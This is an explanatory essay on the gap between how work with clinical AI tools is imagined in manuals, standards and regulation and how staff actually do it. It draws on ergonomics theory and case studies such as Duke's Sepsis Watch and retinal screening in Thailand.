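# Work as imagined and work as done around AI tools in operational settings

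## What is the difference between work as imagined and work as done?

Work-as-imagined and work-as-done are terms from ergonomics and safety research. Work-as-imagined is what people assume about how a job is or should be done, and work-as-done is how people actually do it. The distinction is useful for AI tools because designers, vendors and managers have to imagine users long before they meet any. They build their assumptions into manuals, training and staffing plans, which operators (anyone who uses the tool to do a job, such as a nurse, a developer or a driver) then have to work with.

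In a hypothetical hospital ward with 24 patients, software scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sends an alert to a nurse's phone when the score crosses a threshold. The manual's only line on what happens next is "clinician reviews each alert". On a quiet afternoon, the nurse does review each one.

One night in January, with a colleague off sick, a nurse's phone buzzes with 31 alerts before six in the morning. She stops opening the alerts for bed 4, a man whose heart has raced since his operation and who has set off the tool every night this week. An alert for bed 9 looks odd, so she takes the patient's temperature again by hand. For bed 12 the tool recommends calling the doctor, but she examines the patient and decides not to. In between, she rings the laboratory about a missing blood result and asks an assistant to watch the far bay. At four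 o'clock she marks the nine alerts still on her list as "reviewed" without opening them, because unanswered alerts keep buzzing and she can't hear the call bells. In the morning the ward manager's screen shows all 31 alerts as reviewed.

### Hollnagel's account

Most people now use the definitions from *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, a short article by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2017) in the magazine of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Work-as-imagined means the assumptions, "explicit or implicit", that people have about how they or others should work. Work-as-done means what they do, either in a specific case or routinely. The line in the manual is part of work-as-imagined, and so are unwritten assumptions, such as that alerts arrive one at a time or that the nurse has a few free minutes for each.

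Imagining work is unavoidable. Designers do it when they build a tool, managers when they draw up a rota, and investigators when they ask after an accident how the work should have gone. Hollnagel complains that the investigators' question is often reduced to "if only they had done X". He also regrets that organisations examine work-as-done closely when something has gone wrong but almost never when the day went well. On the invented ward, for example, nobody will ask about the nine alerts unless a patient comes to harm.

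Hollnagel then separates assumptions about one's own work, which he calls egocentric, from assumptions about other people's work, which he calls allocentric. The nurse came on shift with some idea of how the night would go, and she had probably revised it by eleven. Because she both imagines the work and does it, in the same place and at the same time, she notices a mismatch quickly and can change either the plan or the work. Whoever wrote "clinician reviews each alert" may have done so in another country two years earlier, and won't learn what happened that night in January unless someone tells them. Hollnagel thinks such people do their best with too little time and with information that is late, incomplete and partly obsolete. But he also thinks it is practically impossible to predict how other people's work will unfold, elsewhere and later. Nurses, like managers and vendors, make allocentric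 assumptions too, such as about how the vendor chose the alert threshold.

Anyone who imagines the work also imagines the conditions in which it will be done, which Hollnagel calls the "World-as-Imagined". The instruction "Clinician reviews each alert" works if there is full staffing, the phones work and blood results arrive on time. People who plan work tend to assume that they know the conditions and can keep them within narrow limits. Hollnagel allows that chip and pharmaceutical manufacturers come close to this, at considerable cost. He considers it unattainable in most other industries, including aviation, and perhaps not even desirable there. His argument implies that a more detailed manual would not close the gap between work as imagined and work as done, because the extra detail would rest on further guesses about the ward.

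Hollnagel considers it misleading to ask whether work as imagined or work as done is right. Historically, he writes, the plan was considered right and the practice a less effective way of doing the same thing. He finds that view in the time-and-motion studies of Taylorism and again in modern quality management and "Lean". Someone who starts from it will see only deviations, and usually only those in one direction. Yet he doesn't want planners simply to copy practice into the procedures, because practice keeps changing with demands, resources and working conditions. He wants organisations to find out what shapes the work and then keep its variability within acceptable limits. *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, a book chapter by Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, likewise presents the two concepts as a way to compare expectation and practice without declaring either one wrong.

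He does somewhat favor work-as-done. In the 2017 article, he also tells safety managers to go by work-as-done and not to rely on work-as-imagined. In a passage that appears in Patient Safety Learning's *Reflection on the varieties of human work and how they apply to healthcare*, he complains that we rarely consider that "work-as-done in some basic sense is right".

Work as done is sometimes plainly worse than work as imagined. HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a set of short accounts by clinicians printed in the same issue as Hollnagel's article, includes an example. Ken Spearpoint, a consultant nurse, writes that practitioners giving resuscitation almost always push too much air or oxygen into the patient's lungs, despite years of international guidelines and training. Anaesthetists know that this harms patients, and say so when asked, but don't notice themselves doing it.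 The practice is wrong here even though the guideline is right. Ordering people to comply wouldn't help, since they believe they already do. This is one clinician's summary, but one good case is enough to show that practice isn't always right. Hollnagel's Safety-II programme, which studies why things go right, is one attempt to deal with this problem. Another is the opposite worry about normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because no harm has followed yet.

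### What the rules require and what people admit to

Two terms are not enough to describe work on a ward. The manual differs from the vendor's unstated idea of how a nurse works, and what the nurse tells her manager may match neither the manual nor what she did that night. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and human factors specialist, proposed four "varieties of human work" in a 2016 blog post, and Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) reproduces the central paragraph. Shorrock adds two terms to the original pair: work-as-prescribed, which is work as set out in procedures, manuals, rules and instructions for use, and work-as-disclosed, which is what people say or write about how they work. The four usually overlap, but never completely.

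All four appear in an account of operating-theatre lasers by the surgeon Craig McIlhenny, another HindSight contributor. Work-as-prescribed is the safety policy, which a laser protection supervisor from a distant site writes when the hospital buys the machine, without knowing local practice. Nobody updates it afterwards. Work-as-imagined is that the team follows the policy to the letter. If the policy doesn't suit the way the team uses the laser, the team tends to develop its own workarounds, which become work-as-done. When the supervisor visits, the staff say that everyone follows every rule. Work-as-disclosed therefore matches work-as-imagined, which confirms what the supervisor already believed. Only after an accident does the out-of-date policy matter again, as the standard for judging the team.

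Some prescribed work has hardly any connection with what people do. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisation. Of these, 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, even counting their authors. He suspects such documents exist mainly so the organisation can point to them after an incident.

*Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) gives several reasons why people describe work inaccurately. They may fear the consequences of an accurate account, not know the work well, often because they don't do it themselves, or find the technical details hard to put into words. *Mind the Gap* (Shorrock, 2021) uses the label "taboo" for practice that departs from the rules and that people keep quiet about. In one of its examples, the rules require nurses to prepare each intravenous injection immediately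 before giving it, but according to a pharmacist in the HindSight collection, short-staffed nurses sometimes prepare doses in advance to save time.

The same slides add further varieties, among them work-as-measured, which is what the ward manager's screen shows. The figure of 31 reviews accurately counts how often the nurse pressed a button, but the manager will very likely read it as a count of clinical judgements. If the manager then asks how the alerts are going and the nurse answers "we review them all", that answer matches both the screen and the manual, so the manager would have no reason to look further.

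### Task and activity

The idea is much older than these terms. Shorrock traces it to 1950s French ergonomics, and arguably to 1940s research on aircraft accidents and cockpit design. He and Hollnagel both credit *L'analyse du travail*, a 1955 book by the neuropsychologist André Ombredane and the statistician Jean-Marie Faverge.

Ombredane used a different pair of terms. In an introduction quoted by Daniellou (2005) in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, Ombredane tells the analyst of work to study "the What and the How", meaning the requirements of the task and how the workers under observation really meet them. Ombredane and Faverge selected adults for training courses, and they had found that the aptitude tests of the day did not correspond to real jobs. They were therefore asking what a job demands of a person, which is slightly different from asking whether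 people follow the plan.

In 1983, Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc gave sharper definitions. A task, they wrote, is a goal given under determinate conditions, a formula they took from the Soviet psychologist Leontiev. Activity is everything a person brings into play to respond to the task. Université de Nantes' *Tâche*, a sheet of definitions for students, has the French wording. On the ward, the task is to deal with each alert. The activity includes walking to bed 12, listening for the call bells and deciding what can wait until five. An observer could film the walking but would have to infer the listening and deciding.

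French-speaking ergonomists also explained why the two differ. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011) lists the reasons: operators use different strategies, and the same operator varies from day to day; the environment fluctuates; random events call for responses that the prescription doesn't cover; and planners often set the task without correct knowledge of the conditions. It gives the example of a 1972 study in which Sperandio observed that air traffic controllers switched to simpler strategies as traffic grew, rather than just doing the same work faster. Sperandio interpreted this as an attempt to keep their load bearable while still meeting the requirements of the job.

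This school finds the worker's own contribution in the gap. *For a Psychosocial Approach to Decent Work* argues that what people construct in response to a task is always different from the task others expected of them, and that the difference indicates what they have added. "Always" may be too strong for everyday purposes. Shorrock uses the category "congruence" for work that people do exactly as the procedure lays down, such as setting standard pressure in aviation.

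### Names for what operators do around a tool

"The gap" is too coarse a term for field research, because the nurse did several quite different things that night.

Marking nine unopened alerts as reviewed was a workaround, because the review button is meant to record a judgement and the nurse used it to silence a phone. The computing researcher Les Gasser defined the idea in 1986. According to *A chronology of definitions*, he said that people work around a system when they intentionally use it in ways it was not designed for, or when they avoid it and get the work done by other means. Gasser traced such behaviour to "resource slip", a shortage or mismatch of something the task needs, such as time, budget or attention. He also described two other responses, fitting (roughly, adjusting the work or the system until they suit each other) and augmenting (doing extra work to make up for the system's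 shortcomings). *Theory of Workarounds*, by Alter, later offered a deliberately broader definition, and researchers have not always used the word for the same thing, so one study's count of workarounds may not be comparable with another's.

Ignoring bed 4 was selective non-use, because she disregarded the tool for one patient and kept using it for the others. Whether it was also a workaround depends on what she did instead, which could matter a great deal to the patient. If she checked on him every half hour, she avoided the tool and did its job by other means, which fits Gasser's second clause. If she put nothing in its place, it was only non-use.

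Taking the temperature again at bed 9 was an informal check, a test of an AI output that an operator chooses to make although no procedure requires it. Extra checking can help make up for gaps in knowledge. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a 1989 study of power-plant start-ups by De Keyser and Housiaux, who compared engineers with plant operators. The operators knew less theory and sometimes misunderstood how the process variables were linked. They still performed almost as well as the engineers, and they considered more variables and verified more often.

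Not calling the doctor about bed 12 was an override, meaning that somebody considered the case and decided against the tool's recommendation. After a while, nobody considered the alerts for bed 4 at all. A log that records only "no call made" would have the same entry for both patients.

The call to the laboratory and the word with the assistant were articulation work, the sociologist Anselm Strauss's term for the coordinating work that fits tasks, people and tools together and gets work back on track after an interruption. This work breaks no rule, and the manual's author would probably not object to it. But it doesn't appear in the manual or on the manager's screen, although without the blood result the nurse would have had less information for judging an alert.

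Two further terms describe states of mind rather than actions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to assume all is well when it gives no alert, instead of checking for oneself. People with alert fatigue pay less attention to alerts because they receive so many, most of which turn out not to matter. One person can easily rely too much on a tool and also pay too little attention to it. By four in the morning, the nurse might no longer notice the alerts from bed 4, and also feel unworried about bed 15, which she hasn't checked since midnight because the phone never buzzed.

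## What do safety analyses and vendor documents assume about the user?

On the invented ward, the line "clinician reviews each alert" would have come near the end of a series of documents. A manufacturer starts with an intended-use statement, which sets out what the tool is for, who uses it and where. Its safety team then lists hazards, the ways the tool could contribute to harm, and looks for a risk control for each one, a measure the team relies on to prevent or reduce the harm. If the control depends on a person, the manufacturer writes it into the instructions for use, and somebody trains the staff to follow them.

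The sepsis tool's hazard list might pair the hazard "false alarm leads to unnecessary antibiotics" with the control "clinician reviews alert before treating". The analyst can then rate the remaining risk as low. But that rating is valid only if the clinician has read the instructions, has a few minutes for each alert, can tell a false alarm from a true one, and feels free to disagree with the software.

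### The reviewer in public documents

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ContaCT, software from Viz.ai that searches brain scans for signs of a blocked large vessel and alerts a stroke specialist by phone. Under its indications for use, the specialist remains responsible for viewing the full images, and the compressed preview on the phone is not for diagnosis. This assumes that a specialist who gets an alert while away from a suitable screen will go and find one before making any decision.

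Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, also need a reviewer. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing, incorrect and delayed information among the clinical hazards. It tells organisations to "ensure users review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions", and suggests training to reinforce this responsibility. Patient Safety Learning calls clinician approval one of the most critical protections against invented or missing content. NHS England's information governance guidance recommends additional validation for harder cases such as translation, as Digital Health reported in *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

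The adoption guidance also describes scribes as "requiring minimal user intervention" and lists lower clinician workload as a benefit. Careful review uses some of the time saved. It is also difficult, because to notice a missing allergy, a clinician has to remember that the patient mentioned one. NHS England seems aware of this, since it suggests asking suppliers whether users can see the transcript and for how long.

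Which rules apply to a tool can depend on the assumption that users will review its output. NHS England considers a scribe unlikely to be a medical device if it only transcribes and its text is "easily verified by qualified users", whereas one that summarises with generative AI probably is. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

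### What the rules require

Medical device standards don't allow manufacturers to assume a perfect user. IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A confusing screen can cause a use error, so the term doesn't imply that the user was at fault. ISO 14971, the risk management standard, adds reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use, deliberate or not, that the manufacturer didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

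IEC 62366-1 also has a category called abnormal use, for deliberate violations that no further reasonable change to the user interface would control. Its usability process does not require manufacturers to assess or reduce the risks of abnormal use. The nurse who marked nine unopened alerts as "reviewed" acted deliberately and against the instructions, so a manufacturer might classify her workaround as abnormal use. Foreseeable misuse seems the better label, because the phone buzzes until someone presses the button, which makes the press easy to predict, and a designer could have added another way to silence it. That label would oblige the manufacturer to deal with the problem.

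ISO 14971 ranks risk controls. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then turn to safety information and training. A review step that appears only in the manual belongs to the last group.

The EU's AI Act has a similar ranking for high-risk systems. Under Article 9, as published by the European Commission, providers (the companies that supply such systems) must evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also consider the training "to be expected by the deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system, and the "presumable context" of use, so in effect they must imagine the work. Their duty covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and these measures do not include changing a hospital's night rota.

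Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. The nurse's override at bed 12 is the sort of decision the article is meant to protect. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

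Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers may organise their own resources, so the provider can specify a review without having to ensure that anyone has time to do it.

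As of December 2026, Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them to these dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the *AI Act* briefing from European Parliament Research.

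The amendments reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) do not change the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 26, but they soften a separate duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An analyst therefore can't assume that users are well trained just because their employer complies with the law.

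In England's health service, the standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to manage clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisations that deploy it. Both manufacturer and deployer must assess the risks, so someone who knows the ward has a chance to correct the manufacturer's assumptions about it. The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 named AI governance as a critical gap and wanted stronger monitoring after deployment.

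Compliance is another weak point. Care organisations must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply, though NHS England expects future revisions to use its newer, stronger powers. *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, a set of slides from BCS, the British computing society, includes a claim that in a typical NHS trust three in four digital tools influencing patient care can't demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements. If that is roughly right, many hospitals never test the manufacturer's assumptions, either on paper or on a ward.

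The FDA's main human factors guidance, from 2016, recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, where a use error could cause serious harm, and test them with representative users. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends describing how people would use the device within their workflow and encourages plans for monitoring its performance after release. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of such devices in real use, including how clinicians' patterns of use affect it over time. These are recommendations and questions, so they don't create a general duty to watch how operators work.

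### The arithmetic of human review

A simple formula shows how much a safety analysis can depend on the reviewer:

Wrong outputs that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × share of errors caught on review).

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs a week and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured how often real users, such as software developers, catch errors.

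| Share reviewed | Share of errors caught on review | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2 |
| 100% | 60% | 8 |
| 50% | 90% | 11 |
| 50% | 60% | 14 |

Anyone who assumes that staff work as in the top row when they work as in the bottom row will underestimate errors sevenfold, even though the software is the same in both. At two minutes each, 1,000 reviews a week would take 33 hours, close to a full-time job, so a busy team has a strong reason to shift toward the practices in the lower rows.

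The formula assumes that operators choose what to review without regard to where the errors are. If they can tell which outputs look suspicious, reviewing half could catch more errors than the table suggests. If the errors look as fluent and plausible as everything else, the operators' choice won't help much. The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If they check everything and wrongly change 1% of the 980 good outputs, they add about 10 new errors, which is more than the 2 they missed in the top row. Operators also can't review an alert that was never issued, so for a sepsis tool the calculation covers false alarms but not missed patients.

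Better software may not solve the problem. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the tool makes only 5 mistakes a week. But if the staff come to trust it and their catch rate drops from 90% to 60%, 2 mistakes a week get through, as before.

### Why people make poor monitors

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial control rooms and aircraft, gave reasons to expect such a drop. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts that the designers couldn't automate. One of these is watching the machine in case it fails. Research on vigilance had shown that even motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

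The person monitoring the machine also needs to know what a correct result looks like, and that knowledge fades without practice if the machine does all the work. If the machine decides faster or uses more information than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge considered making operators keep a log, a traditional way to hold their attention, but observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone on the ward can likewise press "reviewed" without noticing what they are reviewing.

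Part of her argument only partly fits modern AI tools. A doctor who edits an AI scribe's notes handles every output, rather than watching a display that rarely changes. Her points about fading skill and the difficulty of checking a machine that uses more information than the checker has considered apply more readily.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and compared them with the evidence on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and lets them shift blame onto front-line staff. He recommended requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both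 to public review.

Review can still be useful despite Green's criticism. Even in the table's bottom row, reviewers remove 6 of the 20 errors, which helps as long as they don't add too many of their own. His criticism undermines the habit of relying on review without measuring it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't adequately address design and context as its causes. The nurse with 31 alerts could understand the bias and still have no time to act on that knowledge. Regulators would also struggle to check compliance because it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective", as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out.

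### What user testing can show

Device standards already require manufacturers to test with users. Under IEC 62366-1, manufacturers try out early designs and then evaluate the finished interface, usually in simulated use. These tests are good at finding problems such as a misread score or a button that nobody can find. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. With 15 participants, the chance that at least one runs into a problem is about 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵) if it affects one user in five, but only about 14% if it affects one in a hundred.

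Another problem with tests of human review is that they probably overstate the share of errors people catch in normal use. With a 2% error rate, a session of 20 outputs would contain a wrong one less than half the time, so the testers have to plant some. If they plant five, a quarter of the outputs are wrong, and participants soon learn to be suspicious. In laboratory searches reported by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

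A session of an hour or two also cannot show what people do after six months of mostly correct outputs, or at four in the morning with a colleague off sick. Somebody has to observe the tool in use to find that out. The British medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, tried this with the company Newton's Tree in its AI Airlock, a programme for testing AI medical devices against existing rules. In *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the MHRA reports that continuous monitoring could detect clinicians becoming over-reliant on AI through fatigue and time pressure.

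## What work do nurses and other staff do to keep hospital AI running?

On 5 November 2018, the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a sepsis tool called Sepsis Watch. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, spent days there shadowing and interviewing nurses and physicians. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) concluded that the tool depended on work that often goes unseen and undervalued, most of it done by the hospital's rapid response nurses.

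The other main account, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu et al., 2020), is based on interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019, each lasting about 35 minutes. Four of the fifteen had helped to develop the tool, and five of the paper's authors are named inventors of its model. People with these ties are likely to present the tool favorably, so the complaints in the study are probably more reliable than the praise.

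### From risk score to treatment

Every hour, a hospital's sepsis model estimates a patient's chance of meeting the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The patient's card on a nurse's tablet turns red if the estimate is above 60%, and black if the patient already meets the criteria. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that only about one in five high-risk flags was right at the 60% threshold.

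*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the tool's designers agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and that clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 were at high risk. The tool still relied on staff, because it had no direct link to bedside monitors and worked from data that nurses had verified.

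The designers also had a good reason to send the alerts to a nurse. An earlier warning system at Duke had shown clinicians pop-ups, more than 100 a day for some patients, and the clinicians cancelled 86% of them. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) gives a figure of 63.4%. The new alerts therefore went to the rapid response nurses, who have critical care experience and look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. One of them carried the tablet for a 12-hour shift on top of those duties. The designers had given her coloured cards that she could read at a glance. The nurses added a standardised paper form, which they filled in alongside the app. The developers didn't try to get rid of the form, but in January 2019 they raised the limit on comments from 80 to 200 characters and added flags for treatments that physicians had ordered but staff had not yet given.

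When a patient's card turned red, nurses were instructed to phone the emergency physician. They began opening the patient's full record first, to see why the patient had come in and what the emergency staff had written. Sendak and colleagues state that the design team had not specified this chart review before launch, so it began as an informal check. By November 2020, when Sandhu and colleagues published their paper, their description of the official workflow included chart review.

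The check also gave the nurse information to use when phoning a sceptical physician. In the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, says, "We would gather more information to arm ourselves for that phone call."

The nurse then had to decide when to call the physician. The design assumed a prompt call about each patient, but in practice nurses grouped several patients from one area into a single call, avoided shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that they drew on what they knew of the physicians' schedules and moods. Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* says they settled on one call a day covering several high-risk patients. The looser grouping that Sandhu and colleagues describe seems more likely, because with only one call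 a day, a patient flagged red just after the call could have waited most of a day.

This tact may harm patients. Some nurses felt uneasy phoning about a patient whose record was nearly empty, and waited for more results. One said it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with a resuscitation. The model predicts only four hours ahead, so a two-hour wait could use up half the warning time. Sandhu and colleagues write that future versions of the programme need to anticipate these delays, but they could not tell from their interviews how often a delay harmed anyone.

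On the phone, the physician might tell the nurse that the man looked fine. Sometimes the physician asked why the software indicated otherwise, and she couldn't say, because the developers had chosen not to build in explanations. Instead she mentioned his cough, his test results and the treatment he had already had, partly to show that she had read his record. Some staff came up with their own theories about the software. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched the record for keywords, and one doctor told coworkers to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The developers changed their training and documentation after hearing from Elish and the nurses.

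Some of the physicians' doubts were sound. One complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This is plausible, since the model's inputs include tests and treatments that clinicians order when they already suspect sepsis. Such calls interrupted him and gave him no new information. The hospital later stopped requiring nurses to call when the emergency physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

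If the physician agreed that the man needed treatment, the nurse tracked the tests and antibiotics due within three and six hours. The designers had prepared this step best, because clinicians at Duke believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. Even so, the team soon corrected the plan by having nurses phone the bedside nurse directly, instead of asking the charge nurse who managed intake to pass the message on.

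### Why Elish and Watkins call this repair

Nurses at Duke did not normally phone senior emergency physicians to suggest a diagnosis. In Hao's account, one of them recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" The two groups worked in different parts of the hospital and mostly didn't know each other. Nurses who had never seen a patient were now informing the physician treating him, which was also unusual. Some physicians asked whether they could be sued for malpractice if they received a call and decided not to treat.

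Elish and Watkins describe these upsets as breaks in the hospital's social structure that somebody had to repair before the software could be useful. They don't mean that the nurses put things back as they were. A Data & Society article that McNealy (2020) shared on a mailing list for maintenance researchers describes repair as "creating a new set of practices and possibilities".

That is only partly true of Duke, because the nurses also took care to leave the physicians' authority intact. They called physicians, who ranked above them, but the physicians still made the decisions. One nurse told Sandhu that she didn't argue if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis. *At MIT Sloan, Examining How AI Is and Isn't Improving Health Care* (Baskin, 2026) describes the work of Kate Kellogg, an ethnographer who has studied the same project and considers protecting doctors' autonomy the main purpose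 of the nurses' tactics.

Head nurses and the project team shared the repair work with the nurses. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues, and in the four weeks before launch the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the departments. Some nurses liked the new role. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients because it let her use her mind differently.

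It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the software. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) credits Sepsis Watch with an 89% increase in compliance with the national sepsis treatment standard since 2018, and a 27% fall in deaths relative to the number expected. But the hospital planned to evaluate the system by comparing results before and after launch, which can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the phone calls. Royer (2020), summarising the study by Elish and Watkins, writes that they wondered whether care improved because nurses kept reminding physicians about sepsis. If so, a hospital that bought the software without employing anyone to make the calls might gain very little.

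### Eye screening in Thailand

At Duke, the nurses' extra work began after the model had produced a score, but nurses in Thailand had to do extra work to get a result. Google had built a deep learning system to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied it in eleven clinics, observing and interviewing nurses before and after it arrived. Scanzera, Beversluis and colleagues (2023) recount in *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* that, even before the system arrived, the nurses felt burdened by the number of patients and feared that the AI would add to their work.

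The system detected the disease with about 90% accuracy, but it needed clear pictures. Retinal photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupil widens, and only two of the eleven clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Rejecting a poor image is a sensible precaution, since a guess could miss the disease, but the nurse then had to retake the picture, sometimes repeatedly, even when she could read the first one herself. If the retakes also failed, the study's rules sent the patient to a specialist on another day.

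The clinics also had to send the pictures over their internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. In some clinics, nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared that an unnecessary hospital trip would cause hardship. This was selective non-use on the patients' behalf, and measuring only the system's accuracy would not have shown it.

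The researchers eventually changed the protocol so that ophthalmologists assessed the rejected images later. This spared nurses the retakes and patients some of the travel, but it shifted the work to the ophthalmologists.

### Newer fieldwork

Kellogg's research, as Baskin describes it, covers several large US hospital systems, including Duke and Mass General Brigham in Boston. She spends long periods with the teams that build and introduce AI. At Mass General Brigham, she has followed a generative AI system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It highlights the passages behind each alert so clinicians can see what triggered it. At Duke, a nurse had to assemble a case from the record before she phoned. Better design can evidently reduce this work, though somebody still has to read and judge the highlighted passages.

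*Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, an editorial by Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala (2025), describes a Finnish study by Marja Alastalo and Iiris Lehto of a software robot that automates routine data work in healthcare. It reports that human experts stepped in to smooth a process that kept running but never worked quite as it should. For *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, another Finnish study, Ruckenstein (2025) examined planning documents for Apotti, a health data platform, and talked with doctors about using it. Apotti is not an AI tool, but doctors had problems with it similar to those staff have with AI tools. Ruckenstein describes "corrective clicks", workflow fixes and cosmetic repair, and argues that such efforts can fail to restore stability or to teach anyone anything. In the Duke case, by contrast, the developers listened and the app improved.

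Staff can also create new problems while solving others. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026), which draws on fieldwork around a machine learning tool in a preventive care programme, criticises earlier theories for tracing every such problem to design and neglecting what users do. The delayed calls at Duke fit this criticism, since the nurses' way of dealing with irritated physicians created another problem.

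Bailey and colleagues (2020) conducted an ethnography of how two English hospitals introduced an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury. They found that when coordinating the algorithm's work hid the work of care, the organisation came to focus on the algorithm instead of people.

### Who pays for it?

Duke Health paid to develop Sepsis Watch, and the project team estimated that its staff spent about 8,000 hours on the work, excluding students and clinical fellows. The hospital also discussed staffing with nursing leaders and created a full-time post to work with front-line staff. This was generous by the standards of hospital software. Walker (2024), in a presentation on health technology policy, describes repair work as often "unplanned for".

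Even at Duke, the amount of work needed to keep the tool running is harder to find. The weekly reports counted how many patients appeared on the tablet, how long they stayed on the first list, how many moved to treatment, and whether they got their antibiotics and tests on time. They did not count calls or hours of chart review. If a nurse held back a call until the physician was free, the reports would have shown only that the nurse was slower. The planned clinical evaluation measured treatment, deaths and length of stay, but not nurses' time.

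If a nurse spent ten minutes on each of 21 patients a day (the ten minutes are a guess), the work would take about 1,280 hours a year. After a little over six years, the total would equal the hours spent building and launching the tool.

The people who do the work are often not the ones who benefit. Scanzera and colleagues planned an AI eye-screening service for a Chicago clinic where 822 patients with diabetes were overdue for a check. The clinic's leaders stood to gain revenue and better performance scores, while the screening would fall to medical assistants, who already brought patients to their rooms, answered messages and restocked supplies. The planners saw this and made limiting the burden on staff a main requirement, but they were describing a plan, so it is not yet clear whether the burden stayed low.

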